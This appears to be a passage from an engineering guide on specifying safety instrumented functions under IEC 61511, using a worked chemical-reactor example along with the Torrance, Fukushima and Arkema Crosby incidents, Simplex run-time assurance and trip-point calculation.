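The next field describes the condition in which the reactor is out of danger. A technician can test that condition only if the field specifies which equipment has to stop, and how completely. The phrase "unit shut down", like "AI system stopped", names an action without specifying what has to be true afterwards. It could also be wrong for this reactor. Shutting down the whole unit would stop the agitator, the motor-driven paddle that stirs the vessel, but the contents need stirring until the chemical already inside has reacted.

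### Write a condition that someone can measure

A better entry would be "Feed enters the vessel at less than 0.5% of the normal rate, the agitator is running, and the temperature is falling and has stayed below 120 °C."

The 0.5% comes from the heat balance. Few valves close perfectly, and any chemical that leaks through still reacts and gives off heat. Suppose that, without cooling water, the vessel loses heat through its walls at 2% of the rate the reaction produces it at normal feed. A 2% leak could then keep the vessel hot indefinitely. With a 0.5% leak, the vessel loses four times as much heat as the leak produces, so it cools. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, gives tight shut-off as an example of a success criterion, but "tight" is as hard to test as "shut down". With a numerical limit, an engineer can choose a suitable valve, and a technician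 can measure the leak during a proof test.

This entry describes the process. The valve position belongs in a separate field, the output actions, where the reactor's entry is "feed valve fully closed". Ed Marszal, in a Kenexis episode on this part of the SRS, largely merges the two fields and would record the safe state as a list of outputs and the position each must reach. That suits the programmer, who can only command outputs. But chemical can still enter the vessel through a leak or a bypass pipe when the valve is closed. If the specification has both entries, a reviewer can ask whether the valve position produces the process state.

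Marszal's advice on which outputs to include is more useful. A SIF should include only the minimum set of outputs sufficient to prevent the particular hazard. A large plant's cause-and-effect diagram may list dozens of actions for one high reading, most of which only make the shutdown orderly. When a fired heater trips, for example, two fuel valves close and a bleed valve between them opens. Closing the fuel valves prevents the explosion, so Marszal leaves the bleed valve out of the SIF. If engineers included every such action, each would add to the calculated PFD, and the function would miss its SIL in the calculation even though the protection was no worse.

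Under this rule, the reactor's function has one output, the feed valve. The safe state also depends on the agitator continuing to run, but the function doesn't start the agitator, which is already running. The agitator therefore belongs in the description of the safe state, not in the list of outputs.

The reactor also takes time to reach this state, because the chemical in the vessel keeps reacting after the valve closes and the temperature rises a little further. A note in the 2003 edition allows for intermediate safe states before the final one, and for processes that are safe only under continuous control. For the reactor, the specifier could allow ten minutes for the temperature to start falling and require the agitator to run for 30 minutes, by which time the remaining chemical has reacted. Without these times, a tester who saw the temperature still rising just after the valve closed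 could not tell whether the function had failed.

### States and outputs that are dangerous together

One related field covers process states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels venting to one flare. If they all vent at once, the pressure in the shared pipe can rise until one vessel can no longer vent and ruptures. In another example, which Marszal takes from oil production, a function diverts incoming oil to an emergency tank when a separator overfills. The tank can fill up too, so the plant needs another function that closes the wells. The reactor would have a similar problem if one pump fed four reactors, because closing three feed valves could force too much chemical into the fourth reactor.

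Another field lists dangerous combinations of outputs. Suppose the reactor's SIS also stops the agitator when its shaft seal overheats. With the feed valve open and the agitator stopped, unmixed chemical would collect in the vessel and could later react all at once. The logic therefore has to close the valve first and keep the agitator turning for another 30 minutes, and the designers have to choose a seal that lasts that long. A faulty logic solver might also produce the combination without any demand. Where this could directly cause the hazardous event, the 2003 edition advises treating the detection of such faults as a continuous-mode function.

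A layer of protection analysis tends to miss both kinds of problem because the team follows one scenario at a time. In a later Kenexis episode, Marszal says he has seen very few dangerous combinations of outputs. He still wants the hazard study's checklist to include a question about them, since otherwise nobody will look. For each output, the team would ask what it does to the process and which other actions could then create a hazard.

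### What happens when the power fails

Engineers often call a valve like the reactor's "fail-safe" because a spring closes it when the current stops. Marszal objects to the term in a Kenexis episode because the valve can also stick open. A specifier can usefully state whether each component needs energy, such as electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure, to reach its safe position.

Marszal's example is a hydrocracker, a reactor that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen at high pressure. If the reaction runs away, a valve opens and vents the contents to the flare. Opening it needlessly damages equipment and sends up an enormous flame, so in many plants a spring holds the valve closed and compressed air has to open it, which makes the actuator energize-to-trip. But the solenoid that admits the air is often de-energize-to-trip, so a power cut opens the valve, while a loss of air pressure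 leaves it unable to open. The standard calls for one entry per function, and Marszal is right that a single entry would be wrong for one of these two components.

The standard allows energize-to-trip equipment, but the 2003 edition requires designers to add a back-up power supply, such as a battery, and to make sure the system detects both a broken circuit and a loss of power.

The reactor's feed valve needs no back-up supply or monitoring because it closes when the power fails. But a power cut also stops the agitator and the cooling pump, which leaves the vessel full of hot, unstirred chemical. To define a safe state for the whole reactor, the owner has to either give the agitator 30 minutes of back-up power or show by calculation that the unstirred vessel stays below 120 °C. If the agitator has back-up power, it needs the same monitoring as an energize-to-trip component, because a flat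 battery would otherwise go unnoticed until the power failed.

### Staying in the safe state until reset

Under the 2003 edition, once the SIS has brought the process to a safe state, it must keep the process there until someone initiates a reset, unless the SRS specifies otherwise. If the reactor's valve reopened as soon as the temperature fell below the trip point, the feed would resume with the cooling still broken. The vessel would heat up again, and each cycle would be another demand on the function. Marszal explains in the Kenexis episode on application programs that the same rule applies when a logic solver restarts after losing power, so its outputs stay in the safe state until reset.

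The SRS must also specify how the function is reset. Marszal prefers resetting each final element separately, because a single button might return a dozen valves to their operating positions at once. Some solenoids have a latch that someone must lift by hand at the valve, in the most dangerous part of the plant, so companies increasingly prefer a reset from the control room. An automatic reset makes sense where leaving a valve in its safe position for a long time would create a new hazard.

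Operators should reset the reactor's valve only after they have found the cause of the trip and restored the cooling. A temperature below the trip point is not enough, because the vessel may be too cold to feed safely after a long shutdown.

### When the system detects its own fault

When diagnostics find a fault in the function's own equipment, such as a broken sensor wire, the required response depends on whether the function has spare devices and on its mode of operation. If a spare device still works, the plant may keep running during the repair. A demand-mode function with only one sensor, like the reactor's, must bring the process to the safe state unless other measures provide at least the same risk reduction while technicians repair the sensor. In continuous mode, a function with no spare must detect the fault and act on it in less time than the hazardous event takes to develop.

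Closing the feed valve is simpler than keeping the reactor running during a repair. Marszal says almost everyone assumes a repair time of 72 hours, and at 0.2 demands a year the chance of a demand in that time is only about 1 in 600. But keeping the reactor running requires substitute measures that match the function itself, and an operator watching a second thermometer probably would not match it. If the plan relies on the operator closing a valve in response to an alarm, the alarm also becomes part of the SIS and has to be independent of the control system.

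An intermediate response is sometimes useful. In the Kenexis episode, Marszal describes a refinery unit that burns hydrogen sulphide to recover sulphur. Operators add pure oxygen to the air to increase throughput, but too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a high-temperature function shuts the inlets. If its temperature sensor fails, tripping the unit might force the whole refinery to shut down. He suggests cutting off only the oxygen and running on air until technicians repair the sensor.

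The response must also use equipment that still works. If diagnostics show that the reactor's feed valve is stuck open, the SRS should require the logic solver to stop the feed pump rather than try to close the valve.

### The explosion at Torrance

On 18 February 2015, an explosion damaged ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while one of its units was in a standby mode called Safe Park. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed what happened in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

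The unit used hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into petrol. The reactor and distillation column on one side contained oil vapour. On the other side, which contained air, a regenerator burned deposits off the catalyst. The exhaust then passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which caught the dust on charged plates that sparked in normal operation. The catalyst moved between the two sides through slide valves. Oil vapour that crossed to the air side could reach the sparks.

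On 16 February, the expander, a turbine in the exhaust line, began to vibrate too strongly, and the control system put the unit into Safe Park. The slide valves closed, the oil feed and the main air blower stopped, and steam flowed into the reactor. Hydrocarbons remained in the column, and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to keep vapour away from the precipitator: a plug of catalyst on top of a closed slide valve, and enough steam to hold the reactor at a higher pressure than the column.

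Six years of abrasion had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the slide valve, and the catalyst plug drained through it within minutes. ExxonMobil classed the valve as safety-critical and tested it by partly closing it, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal.

The expander would not restart, so managers decided to open it for inspection. They reused a written exemption from the usual isolation rules. The exemption had worked for the same job in 2012 and required a steam flow of at least 2,000 pounds per hour, a figure nobody had calculated. An operator later told the CSB that he had asked whether the flow should be much higher, and that his supervisor had replied that the engineers had looked at it.

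On the morning of 18 February, steam was leaking through the worn slide valve and blowing out of a joint that workers had opened in the exhaust line, so they could not safely fit the metal plate meant to seal it. One manager questioned in meeting notes whether the leaking valve invalidated the exemption, but the work went on. To protect the workers, a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds per hour, still well above the written minimum. The column was at roughly twice its 2012 pressure because a leaking heat exchanger was letting light hydrocarbons into it. The reactor pressure then fell below the column pressure, and vapour flowed back through the slide valve.

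A gas alarm sounded at 8:07. At about 8:40 several more went off, and operators began evacuating the unit. They also increased the steam, but too late to prevent the precipitator from exploding at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries from running away. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

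CSB's main criticism of Safe Park is that ExxonMobil checked its barriers only indirectly:

| What had to be true | What ExxonMobil relied on | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| catalyst covers the slide valve | valve in closed position | catalyst level, or the pressure the catalyst exerts |
| reactor pressure exceeds column pressure | steam flow of at least 2,000 pounds per hour | pressure difference between reactor and column |

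Staff already had an instrument that could show whether catalyst was pressing on the valve. Engineers used it in 2012 to confirm that the catalyst was in place. In 2015 it indicated no catalyst, but managers were not monitoring its readings. The existing sensors could not accurately show the pressure difference, and even afterwards CSB could not tell from the data whether the steam barrier had held in 2012. The 2012 success gave managers confidence in the exemption, but that success may have been due entirely to the catalyst.

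Safe Park also made the gas detection ineffective. ExxonMobil had installed carbon monoxide analysers ahead of the precipitator because it expected any escaping hydrocarbons to partly burn in the regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn them, so the vapour passed the analysers undetected.

ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for staying in it, so there was no limit at which operators had to shut the unit down completely. CSB found that the company preferred Safe Park partly because restarting from it was faster, and partly because it thought a full shutdown might be more dangerous. The second reason deserves some weight, since shutdowns and start-ups have their own hazards. But a fair comparison would weigh those hazards against the risk of staying in Safe Park that morning, when one barrier was gone and the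 other was not being measured.

CSB reports that the refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure, confirmed both barriers, and arranged for the precipitator to switch off when the main air blower stops. In 2015, this automatic shutoff would have happened almost two days before the explosion. That would probably have been early enough, although CSB notes that a precipitator may contain ignition sources for hours after shutdown, according to industry references it cites.

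### What must stay true, for how long, and who checks

Safe Park was safe only under certain conditions, and its name made them easy to forget. A specifier can guard against this by asking, for every safe state, what must stay true, for how long, and who checks it. For the reactor, the answers might be:

| What must stay true | For how long | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|
| feed below 0.5% of the normal rate | until operators close a second valve by hand, within 8 hours | field operator, by opening a drain between the two valves to see whether anything still leaks through |
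| agitator running | 30 minutes after the feed valve closes | control room operator, from a speed sensor on the shaft |
| temperature below 120 °C, and falling after the first 10 minutes | until the vessel is below 40 °C | control room operator, from the control system's own sensor |

The limit is eight hours because the vessel eventually becomes too cold for the leaking chemical to react. In eight hours, a 0.5% leak lets in as much chemical as 2.4 minutes of normal feed. Over a 60-hour weekend, it lets in 18 minutes' worth, which could react all at once when someone warms the vessel. The speed sensor is on the shaft because the motor can keep running after its coupling to the agitator breaks.

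Each row also needs an action for when the check fails. At Torrance, the CSB wanted the loss of either barrier to trigger a full shutdown. A shutdown would not help if the reactor's agitator stops after ten minutes, because the feed valve is already closed and there is nothing else to shut down. Operators could inject a chemical that stops the reaction, but the designers would first have to find a way to mix it in without the agitator.

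## Specify a function when the process has no passive safe state

Once the agitator has run for 30 minutes and an operator has closed the second valve, the reactor needs no power, control or human action to stay safe. I call this condition a "passive safe state", though the standards do not use the term. Some processes have no such state. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 describes them as safe only under continuous control, for a short or an indefinite time. Switching everything off in such a process can cause the accident.

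| Why stopping is not enough | Example | What has to keep working | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| stored energy keeps coming out | nuclear reactor after shutdown | heat removal | the fuel can lose its heat to the surroundings unaided |
| the material reacts unless something prevents it | organic peroxides, which need refrigeration; styrene, which needs a chemical inhibitor | refrigeration; replacement of used-up inhibitor | someone uses, ships or destroys the material |
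| motion or life support cannot stop | aircraft in flight; hospital ventilator | flight control; air supply | the aircraft lands; the patient breathes unaided |

A driverless car in fast traffic and some AI agents halfway through a task belong in the last row. All these processes need fail-operational equipment, which keeps working after a fault, whereas the reactor's feed valve only has to close.

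### Decay heat at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments are radioactive and continue to give off heat, called decay heat. The table gives approximate figures for a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat. The last column shows how much water at boiling point the decay heat would turn into steam.

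| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5% | 65 MW | 104 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 15 MW | 24 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 2 MW | 3 tonnes |

Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives rounder, higher shares of 7% at shutdown, 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. The lower figures fit better with Yoshida's *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (2011), which finds that the heat falls to a tenth of its initial value in eight hours and to a hundredth by the fourth month.

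On 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan while three of its six reactors were running. According to the timeline in National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), all three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut off outside power, and diesel generators started within about a minute. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and, in Units 1 and 2, the batteries. After that, each reactor depended on whatever cooling could run without the generators.

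| Reactor | Cooling after the earthquake | Estimated core damage, in hours after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | condenser failed when the power did, after about 1 hour | 4 to 7 |
| Unit 3 | two pumps ran one after the other, for about 36 hours in total | 36 to 40 |
| Unit 2 | one pump ran for about 70 hours | 75 to 85 |

The three reactors had shut down at the same moment, and the longer a reactor's cooling lasted, the later its core melted. A working condenser would have circulated water through Unit 1 without a pump, but it holds only enough water for about eight hours before someone has to refill it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*.

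Outside power did not return until 20 March for Units 1 and 2, and 22 March for Unit 3. The National Research Council found that the reactors had been cut off from the sea, which normally absorbed their heat, for far longer than the plant could cope without power. Units 5 and 6 were shut for inspection but still had fuel in their cores. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood. Workers had connected it to Unit 5 by five o'clock the morning after the flood.

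The target for the damaged reactors was "cold shutdown", which *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's owner TEPCO, defines as water in the reactor below 100 °C. The condition lasts only while something keeps removing the decay heat.

### The fire at Arkema Crosby

Plastics manufacturers use organic peroxides to start reactions. These chemicals decompose slowly even in storage and give off heat. Above a critical temperature, they produce heat faster than it can escape and can catch fire. In August 2017, Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, held about 367,000 pounds of peroxides that needed refrigeration. The critical temperature for these products ranged from −5 to 45 °C.

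CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes several layers of cooling. Each of the seven cold warehouses had at least two refrigeration systems. Diesel generators would start if the electricity failed, and workers could inject liquid nitrogen from a tank if the generators failed too. As a last backup, workers could move the peroxides into refrigerated truck trailers, which could normally stay cold for more than a week on a full tank of fuel.

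Hurricane Harvey then dropped more than 39 inches of rain on the site. As the water rose, the crew switched off one warehouse after another and moved the contents into trailers. Early on Monday 28 August, the flood reached the main transformers and the whole site lost power. The generators started, but the crew had to turn them off for their own safety. The flood also disabled the liquid nitrogen system. Forklifts and trucks began to fail, so workers carried the last 2,160 or so containers by hand through chest-high water. Three of the nine loaded trailers could not reach high ground, and water began to enter their fuel tanks.

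Emergency services evacuated the crew on Tuesday and cleared everyone within 1.5 miles, but they kept a highway through the zone open for hurricane relief. One of the three stranded trailers burned on Thursday, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes. The other two burned on Friday. CSB thinks refrigeration was probably still working in the remaining six trailers, which were on high ground. Nobody could safely check, because the instruments measured the air in the trailers and not the peroxides. On Sunday, responders set fire to all six so that more than 200 residents could go home.

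CSB concludes that flooding was a common cause that defeated every layer of protection. This slightly overstates the case if the six trailers were still cold, though the plant could no longer rely on them. Height determined what the flooding disabled, as it did with the generator at Fukushima's Unit 6.

The hazard study for the warehouses recorded no flood risk, although the company's insurer had pointed it out in 2016. Long-serving employees could not remember more than two feet of water, but Harvey brought over five feet to some areas. CSB also found that the plant's safeguards would probably have coped with a 100-year flood, and that industry guidance at the time would not have required enough protection against Harvey. An SRS that lists flooding as a hazard needs to state a depth, because the designer uses it to decide how high to mount the generator.

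### What changes in the specification

Suppose the owner of the example reactor switches to a product that keeps reacting slowly in the vessel after the feed stops. Just after a trip, the product generates heat at 10% of the normal rate, while the walls lose heat at only 2% of that rate. After 72 hours, heat production has fallen below 2%, and the vessel cools by itself. Until then, closing the feed valve is necessary but not sufficient to stop the vessel from heating up.

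The normal cooling system cannot be relied on for those 72 hours, since its failure is what causes the trips. The reactor needs a separate emergency cooling function with its own pump, and several fields look different from those for the feed valve:

| Field | Feed valve | Emergency cooling |
|---|---|---|
| How long it must work | a spring holds it closed, with no time limit | 72 hours after each trip |
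| Failure measure | probability of failing to close on demand | probability of failing to start, and dangerous failures per hour while running |
| Loss of power | valve closes | cooling stops, unless the back-up supply works |
| What belongs to the function | sensor, logic solver, valve | also the generator, its fuel, the water supply and the agitator |
| Response to a detected fault | close the valve | keep cooling by the next available means |
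| Final state | no feed, vessel cooling | contents drained into a tank of cold water |

The 72 hours are the mission time, the period for which a function must keep working after each demand. Some reliability calculations use the same phrase for the equipment's working life, often 20 years, so the specification should define the term. The 2003 edition's list for the SRS has no general field for mission time, and the nearest item covers surviving a major accident. The edition's definition of safety integrity includes "a stated period of time", so the specifier can base an extra field on that.

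The specifier has to derive the mission time from the process. For the reactor, a heat balance gives it. Stored peroxides have no natural end point, so the specifier has to estimate how long it could take to restore normal cooling or get the material off the site. At Fukushima, the mission time would have had to be at least nine days.

Putting the generator and fuel inside the function's boundary makes someone responsible for calculating their failure rates and testing them. It also follows the 2003 edition, which counts cables, tubing and power supplies as part of a system. If the specification treats electricity as something the site provides, the pump's calculated failure rate can look excellent because it omits the most likely reason for the pump to stop.

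The fallback states need an order and a rule for moving from one to the next. The emergency pump could run on mains power, then on the generator. If the pump fails, a raised tank could feed water through the cooling jacket by gravity for perhaps six hours. The last step is to drain the vessel into cold water, which ruins the batch but stops the reaction. If draining takes ten minutes, operators might have to begin at least 20 minutes before the contents would reach 120 °C. Without a written limit, they are likely to spend that time trying to restart the pump. The crew at Arkema believed throughout the storm that the water would soon stop rising.

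A drain tank gives the reactor a passive safe state, but draining the reactor loses the batch. Arkema had nothing comparable, and its final state was a fire with nobody nearby. For such a fire, it is still worth specifying in advance where to put the trailers, how to measure the temperature of the peroxides and when to close the road.

### The failure probability of a 72-hour mission

Suppose the emergency cooling has a dangerous failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour while it runs, including its power and water supplies. According to the exponential formula in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the probability that it survives a mission of length *t* is e^(−λt). The probability that it fails during the mission is therefore:

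*1 − e^(−λt) = 1 − e^(−0.00072) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴ per trip*

At 0.2 trips a year, this comes to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures a year, or one every 7,000 years. Extending the mission from three days to nine would triple the probability.

This calculation assumes that the pump has started. If it stands idle between trips and has hidden failures at the same rate, a yearly proof test leaves about a 4% chance that it won't work when a trip comes, about 60 times the chance of failing during the mission. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%. Running the pump all the time would reveal most failures immediately, and if repairs took 72 hours, the chance of finding it out of action would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴, the same as the chance of failing during the mission. A specification that gives only the hourly rate leaves out the chance that the pump won't start, which may be the larger problem.

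A failure probability also needs a duration. At 7 × 10⁻⁴ per trip, the pump seems to reach SIL 3, but a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is just too high even for SIL 1 in continuous mode. The results differ because the pump has to run for only about 14 hours in an average year. In aviation, the same number is used with different durations. *Design for validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, gives a common requirement for flight-critical parts as a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on average. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit for civil aviation as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is ten times less strict.

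A second, independent pump would in theory reduce the probability of failure from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But if 5% of failures disable both pumps, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, some 70 times higher. If a flood deep enough to stop everything comes once in 500 years, it causes 0.002 failures a year, about 14 times as many as the single pump's random failures during missions. The flood also stops the normal cooling, so the pumps fail just when they are needed. Moving the equipment uphill could remove most of this risk, but a better pump would barely reduce it.

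### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Draining the vessel works only if it starts early enough. Control engineers face the same problem when a simple controller has to take over from a complex one, and a standard design for this is called Simplex. The complex controller runs the system because it performs better, but nobody can verify it fully. The simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, which includes methods that monitor a controller in operation and override it when necessary.

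The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates it with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, however badly the fast program performs.

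It is often impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct, unlike whether a list is in order, so Simplex checks where the command would take the system. It allows the command, good or bad, if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight control software is new and complex. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

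Hobbs and colleagues explain the timing with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule against hitting it, but no controller can now prevent the crash. The states that obey the rule form the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller group from which the fallback controller can keep obeying it. For a car at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a* and a delay *τ* before the brakes act, the distance *d* to the wall must satisfy:

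*d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)*

At 100 miles per hour, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car needs about 147 metres to stop. A decision module that waited until only 50 metres remained would hand over too late, even if the brakes worked perfectly. The safe set also depends on the fallback. If the brakes were half as strong, the handover would have to come at about 272 metres.

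The US Air Force uses the idea to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, Hobbs and colleagues report, but someone still had to fly the aircraft afterwards.

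For vehicles that cannot stop, the fallback can bring them into a motion that is safe to repeat, such as a circle in clear air for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The decision module then has to predict only the manoeuvre into that motion, which has a limited duration. But an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so this fallback needs a mission time too. Some designs also latch, so the simple controller stays in control until a stated condition is met, much like the reactor's reset.

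Taking over too early is safe, but if it happens often, the complex controller adds little benefit. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues address this by preparing several fallback controllers and calculating in advance the states from which each can recover. During operation, the decision module uses the results that fit the current conditions. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

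Simplex is particularly attractive for learned controllers because it limits their authority instead of requiring anyone to verify them (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). Running several copies of a learned controller would be a poor substitute, since they can all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about design faults in general and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

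Designers must then prove that the fallback and the decision module work. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The safe set is also calculated from a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real system behaves very differently from that model. For the reactor, the model would have to include how much unreacted chemical is in the vessel, because if two batches are at the same temperature when the feed valve closes, the one with more left to react can burst the vessel while the other cools down.

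## Choose the measured variable and set the trip point

The reactor's safety function closes the feed valve when the temperature reaches a trip point, which the specification has to state. *IS/IEC 61511-2* gives only an outline of how to choose it. The trip point has to lie outside the normal operating range and below the value that causes the hazard, with allowances for measurement accuracy and the system's response. Those allowances depend on the equipment, so *IS/IEC 61511-2* recommends that the specifier discuss the trip point with the people who design the safety system.

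### Find a variable that moves early enough

Cooling-water flow gives an earlier sign of trouble than temperature, the obvious variable to measure. Both causes on the reactor's list, a stopped cooling pump and a closed cooling valve, cut off the cooling water. A flow meter in the cooling line would detect this within seconds, whereas the vessel takes about five minutes to heat from 80 to 100 °C.

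The flow meter detects only those causes, whereas a Kenexis handbook describes the inputs of a safety function as ways to detect all initiating events. Cooling water that arrives too warm, or a feed pump that is too large, would overheat the reactor while the flow meter read normally. Temperature rises whatever causes the overheating, even if the hazard study missed that cause. It also stays low during a brief, harmless dip in the water flow. A five-minute delay is safe for this reactor, so temperature is the better choice here. In a faster process, the designers might have to trip on either variable.

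Some variables change only after the hazard has begun. The guidance gives the example of a proposal to protect a vessel from overpressure by combining a pressure sensor with a level sensor to reach a higher integrity. By the time the level is high, the pressure may already have exceeded what the vessel can take, so the level sensor adds no protection. Temperature also responds too late when operators feed the reactor cold, so the cold start needs its own function.

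The measured variable can also differ from the one that must stay within a limit. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), in an article by Charlie Gould of the engineering firm Fluor, describes a steam system in which a water spray normally keeps the steam at 230 °C. If the spray fails, the function has to act before the wall of a downstream pipe reaches 280 °C, yet the proposed trip point is a steam temperature of 400 °C. A trip point above the limit can work because the pipe wall heats up more slowly than the steam. Whether it works depends on the timing, which Gould checked with a dynamic simulation.

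### Work back from 120 °C

The example reactor bursts at 120 °C. Engineers rarely know the bursting temperature of a real vessel, so they use a more cautious limit. Chemical Engineering's *Avoiding over pressurization in synthesis reactions* recommends a technical limit for the specific equipment, often the temperature at which the vapour pressure exceeds the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure or opens a relief device. In its example, that limit is also 120 °C, but a runaway reaction would reach only 100 °C, which puts the reaction in the lowest of five risk classes.

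The chemistry may set a lower limit than the vessel does. If the reactor's contents began to decompose and give off heat at 110 °C, closing the feed valve would no longer stop the temperature rise, so the specifier would have to work back from 110 °C. The example assumes that this decomposition does not happen below 120 °C.

After the cooling fails, the temperature rises by 4 °C a minute. The true temperature keeps rising for 100 seconds after it reaches the trip point. Part of this delay comes from the thermowell, a metal pocket that protects the sensor from the chemicals. Ed Marszal points out in a Kenexis episode that the process has to heat the thermowell before the sensor inside can register the change.

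| Allowance | Time | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| sensor reads too low | none | 2.0 °C |
| sensor lags behind the true temperature | 30 seconds | 2.0 °C |
| logic solver and valve act | 10 seconds | 0.7 °C |
| chemical already in the vessel keeps reacting | 60 seconds | 4.0 °C |
| total | 100 seconds | 8.7 °C |

The highest acceptable trip point is therefore:

*limit − error − rate of rise × delay = 120 − 2 − 4 × 100/60 ≈ 111 °C*

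Normal operation determines the lowest acceptable trip point. Ordinary disturbances take the reactor up to 90 °C, and the sensor may read 2 °C too high, so a trip point below 92 °C could stop production when nothing is wrong.

Any trip point between 92 and 111 °C is acceptable, and the specifier chooses 100 °C. In the worst case the temperature then peaks at about 109 °C, which leaves a margin of 11 °C for anything the calculation missed. The trip point is also 8 °C above the highest reading expected in normal operation. Moving it closer to 111 °C would make needless trips slightly rarer but reduce the 11 °C margin.

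The rate of rise is the figure most likely to be wrong, because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. The 4 °C a minute has to be the fastest rate anywhere below 120 °C, not the rate just after the cooling fails. Suppose 4 °C a minute were the rate at 80 °C, and the rate doubled with every further 10 °C. At 100 °C the temperature would be rising by 16 °C a minute, and the vessel would burst about 40 seconds later, just as the valve finished closing.

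### The nuclear industry's version

Nuclear engineers document the same calculation in much more detail, largely because of past mistakes. The industry developed the standard ISA-67.04 in the mid-1970s in response to large numbers of incident reports, according to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000). The current edition, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ISA, 2018), explains in its preface that trip points most often drifted out of compliance because there was too little margin for instrument accuracy, the environment and small variations in calibration. Some plants had set the trip point exactly at the limit in their operating licence, so almost any drift in the wrong direction was a violation.

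The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the 2018 edition in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Following the guide is voluntary, but the underlying regulation requires automatic protection to correct the problem before a variable exceeds its safety limit.

Arnholt (2011), in *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, works through an example for a small reactor that Babcock & Wilcox was designing. The function trips on high pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The chemical reactor's figures fit into the same scheme:

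| Term | Meaning | Arnholt's example | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety limit | value the process must not exceed | not stated | 120 °C |
| analytical limit | value at which the safety analysis assumes that protection starts | 1,047.0 psi | 113.3 °C |
| channel uncertainty | combined error from the sensor to the logic | 31.4 psi | 2 °C |
| limiting trip setpoint | analytical limit less the uncertainty | 1,015.6 psi | 111.3 °C |
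| nominal trip setpoint | value that technicians actually set | 960.6 psi | 100 °C |

The analytical limit separates process questions from instrument questions. The 6.7 °C between 120 and 113.3 °C covers the delays, and someone who knows the reaction has to justify it. The 2 °C below that allows for measurement error, which an instrument engineer can check against calibration records. If the plant buys a more accurate sensor, only the second margin has to be recalculated.

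Arnholt leaves another 55 psi between the limiting and nominal setpoints to cover rounding and assumptions. The size of this margin is a matter of judgement, but it must not bring the trip point so close to normal operation that it causes needless trips.

For a falling variable, the trip point goes above the limit used in the safety analysis. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a low-pressure trip at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The safety analysis assumes that protection starts at 1,920 psi, so the plant sets the trip 25 psi higher, at 1,945 psi.

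### When to add errors and when to combine them

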